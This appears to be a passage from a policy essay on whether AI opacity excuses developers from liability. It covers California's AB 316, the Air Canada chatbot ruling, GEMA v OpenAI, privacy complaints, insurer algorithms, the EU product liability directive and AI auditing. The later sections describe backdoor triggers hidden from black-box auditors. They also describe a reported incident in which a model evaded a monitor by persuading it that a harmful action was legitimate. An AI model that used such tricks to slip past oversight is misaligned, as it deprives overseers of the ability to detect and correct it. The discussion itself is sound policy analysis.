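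The worry about evidence was reasonable, because the original bill did not say what evidence defendants could still present. The claim about strict liability was much weaker, because plaintiffs would still have had to prove negligence under the original bill.

The amendment also narrowed the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an earlier analysis, which predicted that defendants would argue that AI had "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. It therefore rules out only the simplest excuse, that the AI caused the harm and so its developers are not responsible. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm, the defence Abungu expects in court.

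The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no examples of defendants winning with even the crude form of this defense, and the one attempt it described, by Air Canada, had failed in Canada. The Children's Advocacy Institute argues that AB 316 will still save years of litigation by settling the question in advance. It compares the law to the rule in dog-bite cases that a negligent owner cannot blame the dog. Someone who sues a developer for negligence likewise still has to show that the developer was negligent. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make it easier for injured people to prove their cases.

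No court appears to have applied AB 316 yet. Zaharoff (2026) expects the courts to decide how far California's new AI laws reach. An early ruling could come from the twelve lawsuits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026).

A difficult case would be a developer who admits that its testing was careless but argues that the agent then did something so strange that the carelessness was no longer the proximate cause. Some scholars whom Abungu cites think that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link. AB 316 seems to forbid this argument in one sentence and to allow evidence for it in the next. A court could reconcile the two sentences by letting the developer argue that the kind of harm was unforeseeable, but not that the agent's independence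 alone breaks the link. The court would then have to decide how broadly to describe the harm.

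## What companies have argued in court and to lawmakers

California banned a defense that companies had rarely raised in court. Nelson and Salvaggio suspect that companies use opacity as a pretext. Court filings and submissions to lawmakers contain some examples of this, but companies more often argue that someone else is responsible or that the law does not cover what they did.

### Air Canada's chatbot

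In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

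Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and was responsible for everything on its website. He awarded the passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

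Air Canada did not argue that nobody could understand its chatbot, although people often cite this case as an example of a company blaming its AI. It also didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older program with scripted answers, but the company's argument would have been just as bad if it had used a large AI model.

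### Nine German songs

In a dispute over song lyrics, OpenAI made a much more serious argument about how models work. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song with web search disabled, it reproduced recognisable parts of all nine.

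Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records OpenAI's defence in detail. The main arguments were:

- The models do not store or copy specific training data. Their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset.
- Nobody can point to a set of parameters that holds a particular lyric, which makes models different from all earlier copying technologies.
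- The operator of a model does not know beforehand what it will generate in response to a particular prompt.
- The operator cannot completely prevent a model from reproducing training data, because nobody can undo the training or make the model unlearn a particular text.
- The user who writes the prompt determines the output, so the user makes the copy.

OpenAI argued that it could not know the output beforehand and could not make a model unlearn a text. But it also said that its models do not store lyrics, which amounts to claiming some knowledge of what their parameters contain. German courts can require a party to explain facts that only it is in a position to know. OpenAI replied that it had already explained comprehensively how its models work, which suggests that it did not consider them a mystery.

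### What the judges did not need to know

Both sides accepted that researchers do not yet fully understand what each layer of a neural network does. The judges decided that they did not need to determine how memorisation works in detail. They knew that the lyrics were in the training data and saw that the models reproduced them in response to simple questions. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the judges concluded that the models contained them.

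A rough calculation shows why coincidence is a poor explanation. The chorus of one of the songs, "36 Grad", has 25 words, and ChatGPT reproduced it exactly. If a model gave each correct word a 50% chance, it would get the whole chorus right about once in 34 million attempts. GEMA argued that the probabilities for memorised text are often close to 100%. If they were 99% for each word, the model would get the whole chorus right about 78% of the time. So a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can still be quite predictable when it has memorised a text.

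LG München I also rejected OpenAI's argument about parameters. It compared the model to two kinds of file that count as copies: an MP3, which leaves out sounds people cannot hear, and a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still reproduce them recognisably.

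OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs. To show that a user can make a chatbot produce almost any text, it submitted a riddle with 13 questions. One asked for six times six, and another asked for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, Neuer, which is also a German word for "new". Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges agreed that a user can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case because whoever wrote it had to know the lyrics already, whereas GEMA's lawyers had simply asked for them.

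OpenAI also objected that GEMA had told some custom versions of the chatbot that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. This objection is weak, because telling a model that it is an expert does not give it the lyrics to "Über den Wolken".

### Who controlled the output

German law treats the person who controls an infringing act as the one who commits it. The judges found that OpenAI had this control because it had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for the models' architecture and for what they had memorised. The users' prompts were simple and supplied none of the content. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), OpenAI could have lost this control to a user who provoked the output, but not to one who asked an ordinary question.

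OpenAI wanted the court to treat it more like a search engine or an online platform, for which courts have developed special limits on liability. The judges refused because such companies mainly provide access to other people's content, while OpenAI was responsible for the content of its models.

OpenAI decided to train on an enormous number of web pages and how thoroughly to filter them first. It probably collected the lyrics of "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", a children's song about Christmas baking, along with those pages, so it is a slight stretch to say that it chose them. But its decisions about training and filtering are enough to make it responsible for a well-known result of training on other people's texts.

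### Negligence without knowing which song

GEMA could get an order to stop the copying without showing that OpenAI was at fault, but to get damages it had to show at least negligence. The judges found negligence under the strict standard of care that German copyright law requires. Their main evidence was a 2021 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 passages of training data, word for word, from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had confirmed that the passages came from its training data, and one of the study's authors worked at the company. OpenAI had therefore known for years that its models could memorise text and infringe copyright.

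The judges described the risk broadly, much as the heart patient's family would in Abungu's hospital example, rather than asking whether OpenAI could have foreseen that GPT-4 would reproduce the chorus of "36 Grad". OpenAI was probably telling the truth when it said it did not know the exact output beforehand, but this did not show that it had taken care. It could also have found out in a minute by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics.

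OpenAI had called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug". The judges used this against its claim that songwriters had implicitly consented by letting their lyrics appear online. They reasoned that songwriters could hardly be expected to anticipate copying that OpenAI itself regarded as an error.

OpenAI's claim that it could not completely prevent memorisation failed for a different reason. European law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, which it calls text and data mining. LG München I held that this exception covers copies made to prepare the training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model. The court reasoned that the companies operating the models create the risk of memorisation, and that extending the exception would have made songwriters bear all of that risk without payment. It added that if nobody can prevent memorisation with current technology,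 the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. A company that cannot prevent the infringement may therefore have to get permission or use other data.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove data from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests output filters, licences and retraining as ways to comply. A filter can block replies that match a list of protected lyrics without anyone changing or understanding the model's parameters. OpenAI told the court that training a new model takes six months, and the judges thought it reasonable to expect the company to do so.

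The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which have yet to be set. The judges rejected one of GEMA's arguments, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them, because they did not consider this serious enough.

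### The appeal and three other rulings

OpenAI appealed the German copyright ruling in GEMA v. OpenAI in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the appeal was likely to focus on whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on 31 July that it was still under appeal.

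The first judgment is not final. Even if OpenAI persuades the higher court that parameters are not copies of the lyrics, it could still be responsible for the lyrics that appear on users' screens, because the Munich judges made separate orders about the model and its outputs.

A week before their ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns and does not store its training images (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It could not store them all, since the training data took up about 220 terabytes and the model's parameters only 3.44 gigabytes, about one part in 64,000.

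This comparison shows that the model cannot contain everything, but it might contain a few things. The lyrics of nine songs would fit into a few kilobytes. The London judge accepted that models sometimes memorise images, but Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the works in the case.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a California copyright case decided in June 2025, an expert witness used prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the plaintiffs' books. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from them. Meta had trained its models not to output memorised text. The result suggests that a developer can do a lot to limit the output of memorised text, even if it can't erase a text from the model's parameters.

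Taylor Wessing attributes the different results in Munich and London mainly to the evidence. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes a deeper disagreement, at least in a later Munich judgment. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company. Suno denied directly copying the six songs at issue, but the judges again held that a model contains a copy of a work if someone can extract the original from it. That ruling is also not final.

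The courts disagree about copies, but none of these judges needed to know what individual parameters do. Lyrics are an unusually easy case, however, because a judge can compare the output with the original. If a chatbot recommends an overdose, the wrong dose may not appear anywhere in its training data, and it is much harder to say which of the developer's choices caused the error.

### False claims about real people

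Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) pointed out on the day of the first Munich ruling that whether models store data also matters for data protection. European law gives people a right to have companies correct inaccurate personal data about them. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT that rely on this part of the law.

The first complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

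The second complaint, from March 2025, was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

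OpenAI's reply about the birth date is the clearest example here of a company using opacity as a defense, and it is at least partly true. An engineer cannot find a birth date among billions of parameters and correct it. But the person who complained wanted ChatGPT to stop giving the wrong date, which did not require OpenAI to explain or repair any parameters. The company could have looked for a narrower filter, or had the chatbot consult a reliable source before answering questions about people.

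OpenAI has used filters for this purpose before. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he went to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. ChatGPT later would not output his name at all. This solution is crude, and it would be a bad one for a politician whose record voters want to discuss. It would also block correct answers about everyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable objection to blocking too much, but the objection concerns the drawbacks of a remedy, which a regulator can weigh against the harm.

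OpenAI's positions in the two disputes are consistent, because a model with no separate record of a fact has no record to correct. But if regulators and courts accepted both positions, OpenAI could tell a songwriter that the model contains no lyrics to delete, and tell Holmen that it contains no entry about him to correct. Both would still be affected by what the chatbot tells other people.

### UnitedHealth's prediction tool

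The dispute over nH Predict is about secrecy. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used this program to estimate how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The program compares each patient with earlier ones and is not a large language model.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the program's estimates of how long patients would stay in care to override doctors and cut off payment too early. They also allege that its staff had to keep stays within 1% of the estimate, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If that allegation is true, the program in effect made the decision. UnitedHealth denies this and says the program is only a guide and does not decide what the insurance covers.

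The families also allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the reversal rate doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth is in a much better position to work out how many were wrong, because it has the predictions, the decisions and the patients' later records.

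UnitedHealth has resisted disclosing information about the tool without needing to claim that its own engineers cannot understand it. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families continue with those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. A court can decide these by comparing what the insurer promised about who makes decisions with what it did. For that, the families need the company's instructions to its staff more than the program's formula. This supports Cofone's view that the useful questions are about conduct and results.

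### Lawsuits over ChatGPT conversations

Most lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT are about what it said to a user in distress or to someone planning a crime. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months. OpenAI answered in November that his death resulted from misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable" use. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

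OpenAI claimed that it could not foresee how Adam Raine would use the chatbot, which is different from claiming that it could not understand the model. According to his parents, OpenAI's own records show that its monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger while the conversations were going on, which would weaken the company's argument. A court will want to know why the company did not do more, and engineers can answer that without explaining the model's parameters.

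OpenAI's defence in the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, which killed two people in April 2025, also concerns what the user was thinking. Even a perfect explanation of every parameter in ChatGPT would not have revealed what the gunman planned. The strength of the defence depends on what he typed. A shopkeeper has no reason to expect a stabbing when selling a kitchen knife to a stranger, unless the customer has just described an intended victim. OpenAI has the conversations, so the court can check what the company could have noticed.

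State authorities have used opacity as a reason to hold developers responsible rather than excuse them. In a complaint over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General argues that OpenAI should have been more careful because it knew the models were unpredictable.

Courts have issued few rulings so far, but OpenAI won an important one in Georgia in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the chatbot falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes. The journalist had not believed the claim and never published it. Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a product it knew could make errors. The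 court rejected this argument because that standard would have amounted to strict liability.

OpenAI won that case partly because errors like this were well known and therefore foreseeable. A warning worked well for a journalist who could check the lawsuit himself, but it would be much less useful to a suicidal teenager and no use to a bystander who had never opened ChatGPT.

Other chatbot companies have tried defences that do not depend on opacity. When a Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her son's suicide, the company argued that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

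### Telling lawmakers that the problem was solved

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite argument about opacity, claiming that the black-box problem had been resolved. It told a House of Lords committee studying large language models that recent advances also ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm had earlier made a statement to President Biden in response to an executive order on AI.

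The firm confused access to an open model's parameters with an understanding of them. Interpretability had made real progress by 2023, mostly on small models, and the firm could have said so without claiming the problem was solved.

Andreessen Horowitz said that AI models were well understood, which supported its argument against new rules. If that had been true, developers would have had a much weaker excuse for harmful output, because they could have inspected a model and found its faults before releasing it. A company defending itself against a lawsuit may find it more useful to say that models are not well understood. An investor and a developer can take different positions on this, but a single company would contradict itself if it told lawmakers that it understood its model and told a judge that nobody could.

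### What would show bad faith

In these disputes, only OpenAI pleaded ignorance of its own model or an inability to change it, in Munich and in its reply about the wrong birth date. The plea failed in Munich, subject to the appeal. None of the courts described here excused a company because its model was opaque. The defences that worked relied on other grounds, such as a lack of evidence that a work had been copied, a warning to the user, or a federal law that overrode the claim.

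These prominent cases may not be typical. Many disputes end in a settlement, and most people whom a chatbot misleads never sue. Air Canada's argument is public only because Moffatt pursued a claim worth a few hundred dollars. Companies may use opacity as an excuse more often in letters to customers than in court, where judges can ask for evidence.

A company's argument can fail in court without being dishonest. The Munich judges found that OpenAI was at least negligent, but they did not find that it had lied about how its models work. To show bad faith, a critic would need evidence that a company knew its statement was false or had arranged not to find out, such as a written instruction to staff not to run a test because a court might see the result. It would also be suspicious if a company told one person that a correction was impossible after making the same correction for someone more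 powerful, although a technical difference between the cases might explain this.

Most of this evidence is in companies' own files, and outsiders can usually get it only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak. Direct questions sometimes work too. When someone pressed Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner, on the claim that the black-box problem was solved, he gave it up.

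## Whether rules can work without an explanation of the model

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz argued against new rules by claiming that engineers understood AI models well. Other opponents of regulation argue that nobody understands the models well enough to write sensible rules for them.

Governments have long regulated drugs whose workings nobody could fully explain, such as general anaesthetics. To enforce a rule, an official needs to know whether someone has broken it, which may take much less knowledge than explaining how the product works.

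The claim is right about rules for the inside of a model. A law that told developers to delete every parameter responsible for false statements would be useless, because nobody could find those parameters. Amodei gives a similar reason for not yet requiring companies to scan their models. But rules usually ask for something else:

| What the rule requires | What a court or regulator needs to know | Must someone explain the model? |
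|---|---|---|
| Keeping or publishing records | What data and design the developer chose | No |
| Testing behaviour | How often the model does something | No |
| Paying for harm | Whether the model caused the harm and, under some laws, whether it was defective or someone was careless | Seldom |
| Giving reasons for a single decision | Why the model decided this case as it did | Often |

### Records and tests

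The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's July 2025 template covers the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and whether the developer used customers' data or the output of other models. The duty began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers who ignore the duty began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

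A developer can write this summary without knowing what any parameter does. Reflection AI has already published much of the same information about Beam. The summary's weakness is its lack of detail. A songwriter could learn from it that a developer had copied a lyrics website, but not whether a particular song remained after filtering.

Testing how a model behaves doesn't require explaining it either. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) mentions New York City's rule that employers must have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Anyone with the applications and the results can calculate this.

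The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal that a tool rejects everyone with red hair, as in Rane's example. The city's law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.6 complies, though other laws against discrimination may still apply.

### A claim under the EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is a better test of whether the law can cope with opacity, because it deals with people a product has already injured. It applies to products that companies first put on the market or into use from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Liability is strict, so injured people must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers software, even if customers pay nothing for it, but exempts free and open-source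 software that developers supply outside any business.

EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the legislators' reasons for the reform. One was that injured people struggled to gather evidence under the old law, especially as products became more technically complex.

Suppose the patient who took ten times the correct dose of a heart drug lives in the EU and sues the chatbot's developer. The injury counts as damage under the directive. If the chatbot had given bad investment advice and the patient had lost only money, the directive would not cover the loss.

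The patient must first show that the claim is plausible, perhaps with a copy of the conversation and the hospital's records. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of drug questions and earlier complaints about doses. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so handing over the model's several hundred billion parameters would not be enough. If the developer withholds evidence it has to disclose, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

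Suppose the developer complies and finds in testing that the chatbot gets one dose in 2,000 wrong by a factor of ten. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court would consider how the developer presented the chatbot, how people would foreseeably use it and which users it was for. This error rate looks unacceptable if the developer advertises the chatbot for checking prescriptions, but it is harder to judge in a general chatbot that tells users to ask a pharmacist. The judge does not need to know how the model produces the wrong doses in either case.

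Two presumptions might also help the patient. The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect. For example, poisoning is a typical injury when a chatbot recommends overdoses.

Another presumption covers cases that remain unclear even after the developer has disclosed its evidence. It applies if the patient faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", in proving the defect, the causal link or both. The patient must still show that whatever they cannot prove is likely. An expert could do this by running the conversation 1,000 times on a saved copy of the model. If the chatbot recommends an overdose in 40 of those runs, the expert has good evidence of a defect without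 tracing its cause.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the patient misread the answer. It cannot rely on terms of use that exclude its liability. It owes the patient the same compensation even if a hospital also made a mistake, although the patient's own carelessness may reduce the amount.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Opacity could still help the developer through one of the directive's defences. A developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Proving that nobody could explain the defect is not enough. Testing the model with a few thousand questions about drug doses would have revealed the errors, so the defence should fail in the patient's case.

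The defence is narrower than the argument about foreseeability that California's AB 316 still allows. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research if it was accessible, regardless of industry custom. An adviser to the court gave an example of inaccessible research, in which a researcher in Manchuria publishes only in a local Chinese journal that a European manufacturer could not reasonably have read.

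A harder case would be a new effect like the one that surprised the researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. If in 2027 a harmless-looking dataset made a medical chatbot dangerous in a way that no published research had suggested, the developer would say that nobody had reason to look for the danger. A person injured by the chatbot would reply that anyone could have discovered the danger by asking it some ordinary questions. The directive's wording seems to favour the injured person, because its criterion is whether the defect could be discovered. A court might still decide that a test nobody had thought of was not part of the state of knowledge.

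The defence also covers the whole period in which the product is under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers and keeps updating it therefore has to keep up with new research. Member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence altogether. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if the laws are proportionate and in the public interest. A government that thinks AI developers should pay for unknown defects could try to remove the defence for certain AI products.

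The patient's biggest problem may be that product liability law does not cover inaccurate advice, whether or not the model is opaque. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals likewise state that information is not a product.

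If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the developer could argue that it merely provided bad information. The patient could answer that a newspaper that prints a mistaken column has still done its job, while software that miscalculates a dose has malfunctioned. The patient's argument is stronger for a chatbot sold for medical use than for a general-purpose one. Courts have yet to decide whether such an error counts as bad information or a malfunction, and a perfect explanation of the model would not settle the question.

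### Reasons for a refusal

Someone turned down by an automated system may want to know why, even if they have no claim for damages. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her this information or even properly explained why it could not.

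In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, explained what such companies have to provide. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. An EU country cannot have a general rule that trade secrets always come first.

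The court suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. This is easy with a simple scorecard. Suppose everyone starts with 500 points, gains 10 for each year at the same address, loses 60 for each missed payment and needs 520 to pass. A customer who has lived at her address for four years and missed one payment has 480 points. She would have passed without the missed payment, or after four more years at that address.

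A company can run the same kind of experiment on a model it does not understand, but the effect of changing one detail of an application often depends on the other details. Casper and colleagues also warn that many explanations of this kind are misleading when they rely only on a model's outputs. Asking a language model for its reasons is no more reliable, because those reasons may not have affected its answer. The court requires the principles that the company actually applied.

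American lenders have a similar duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse them credit. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. It added in 2023 that a lender may not pick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason was something else. Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But lenders must still give applicants reasons, because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation that implements it.

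Opacity makes these rules hard to obey, but they remain enforceable. A regulator can ask a lender for its reasons, check them against the lender's records and penalise a lender that has no reasons to give. A lender that cannot explain a language model's decisions can use a scorecard instead, though it may be less accurate. These rules in effect keep opaque models out of certain decisions until someone can explain them, which seems reasonable for loans. Demanding an explanation for every sentence a chatbot writes would make much less sense.

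### What auditors miss when they see only outputs

A more serious weakness of rules that rely on tests is that a test can miss a dangerous fault. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues, writing at that time, call this black-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the parameters and activations and fine-tune the model. They use the term outside-the-box access for access to the developer's data, code, documents and internal test results.

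A backdoor shows why black-box access is often not enough. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave well unless a prompt contains a certain sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. An auditor who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. An auditor with access to the model's inner workings could use them to guide the search, and one with access to the training data might find the sequence there. Either method could fail, but both are better than guessing.

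Auditors who see only outputs also cannot tell whether a model has learned to refuse a dangerous request or a separate filter blocks its reply. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A developer that knows which questions an auditor will ask can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Companies have opposed deeper access. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned, but that is a reason to give auditors the parameters, training data and test results as well.

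### METR's review of Anthropic

Better access does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended (misalignment). It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might be better at hiding things, or might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

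Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk had been low in mid-July, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They did not think anyone could confidently rule out misalignment from the evidence, or that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

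A Japanese news article by Kanehiro Akinai (2026) describes some of the reviewers' reasons. Anthropic had used a benchmark to estimate how well its models could evade its internal monitoring. The reviewers objected that the benchmark overlooked some tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. A model later used that trick in a real incident. The reviewers also learned of past misbehaviour that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

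Some of the reviewers' difficulties came from limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it did neither. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get roughly the same access as its own risk team. According to Akinai, the company cannot stop them publishing their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of confidential information and has the final say on what falls into those categories.

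A developer that can remove evidence from an outside report can make its conclusions much harder to check. In November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Researchers at both organisations had the full evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret much of it.

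That uncertainty would remain even if companies disclosed everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before anyone knows how to make the necessary measurements. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, but there is no settled method or standard yet for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a company's tests because it is safe, or because training taught it to do well on tests of that kind.

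Here the claim that people cannot regulate what they do not understand is partly right. Developers could not currently satisfy a law requiring them to prove that a model will never turn against its users. Governments could respond by banning the models or limiting what the models can do and access. For example, they could require developers to keep untested agents off the open internet, which inspectors could check without knowing anything about an agent's aims. They could also require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Even METR's agreement that the risk was low depended mainly on what the models could not do, so it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

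### Whether disclosure could replace accountability

Some people prefer disclosure to penalties and lawsuits. If developers publish their data, test results and known faults, customers can choose safer products, and journalists and rival companies can expose careless developers. Disclosure is cheaper than litigation, and it doesn't force a judge to decide what a reasonable developer would have done with a technology that hardly anyone understands.

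This is a good argument for publishing more, which would help customers who can understand the information and choose another product. But publishing more does little for people who have no choice. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Some went bankrupt, and some lost their children to foster care. Officials reportedly told people who challenged the system that they could not see the data the algorithm had used. Disclosure would have helped these families prove their case, but they also needed someone with the power to stop the authorities and order them to pay compensation.

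Disclosure also gives the developer considerable control over what people learn. A company can publish a clear explanation of its model but withhold the records needed to check it. It can also bury an important result in a document of several hundred pages. Someone must be able to request missing information and act if the response is inadequate.

The new product liability directive gives developers a reason to answer, because a court will presume a defect if they withhold evidence.
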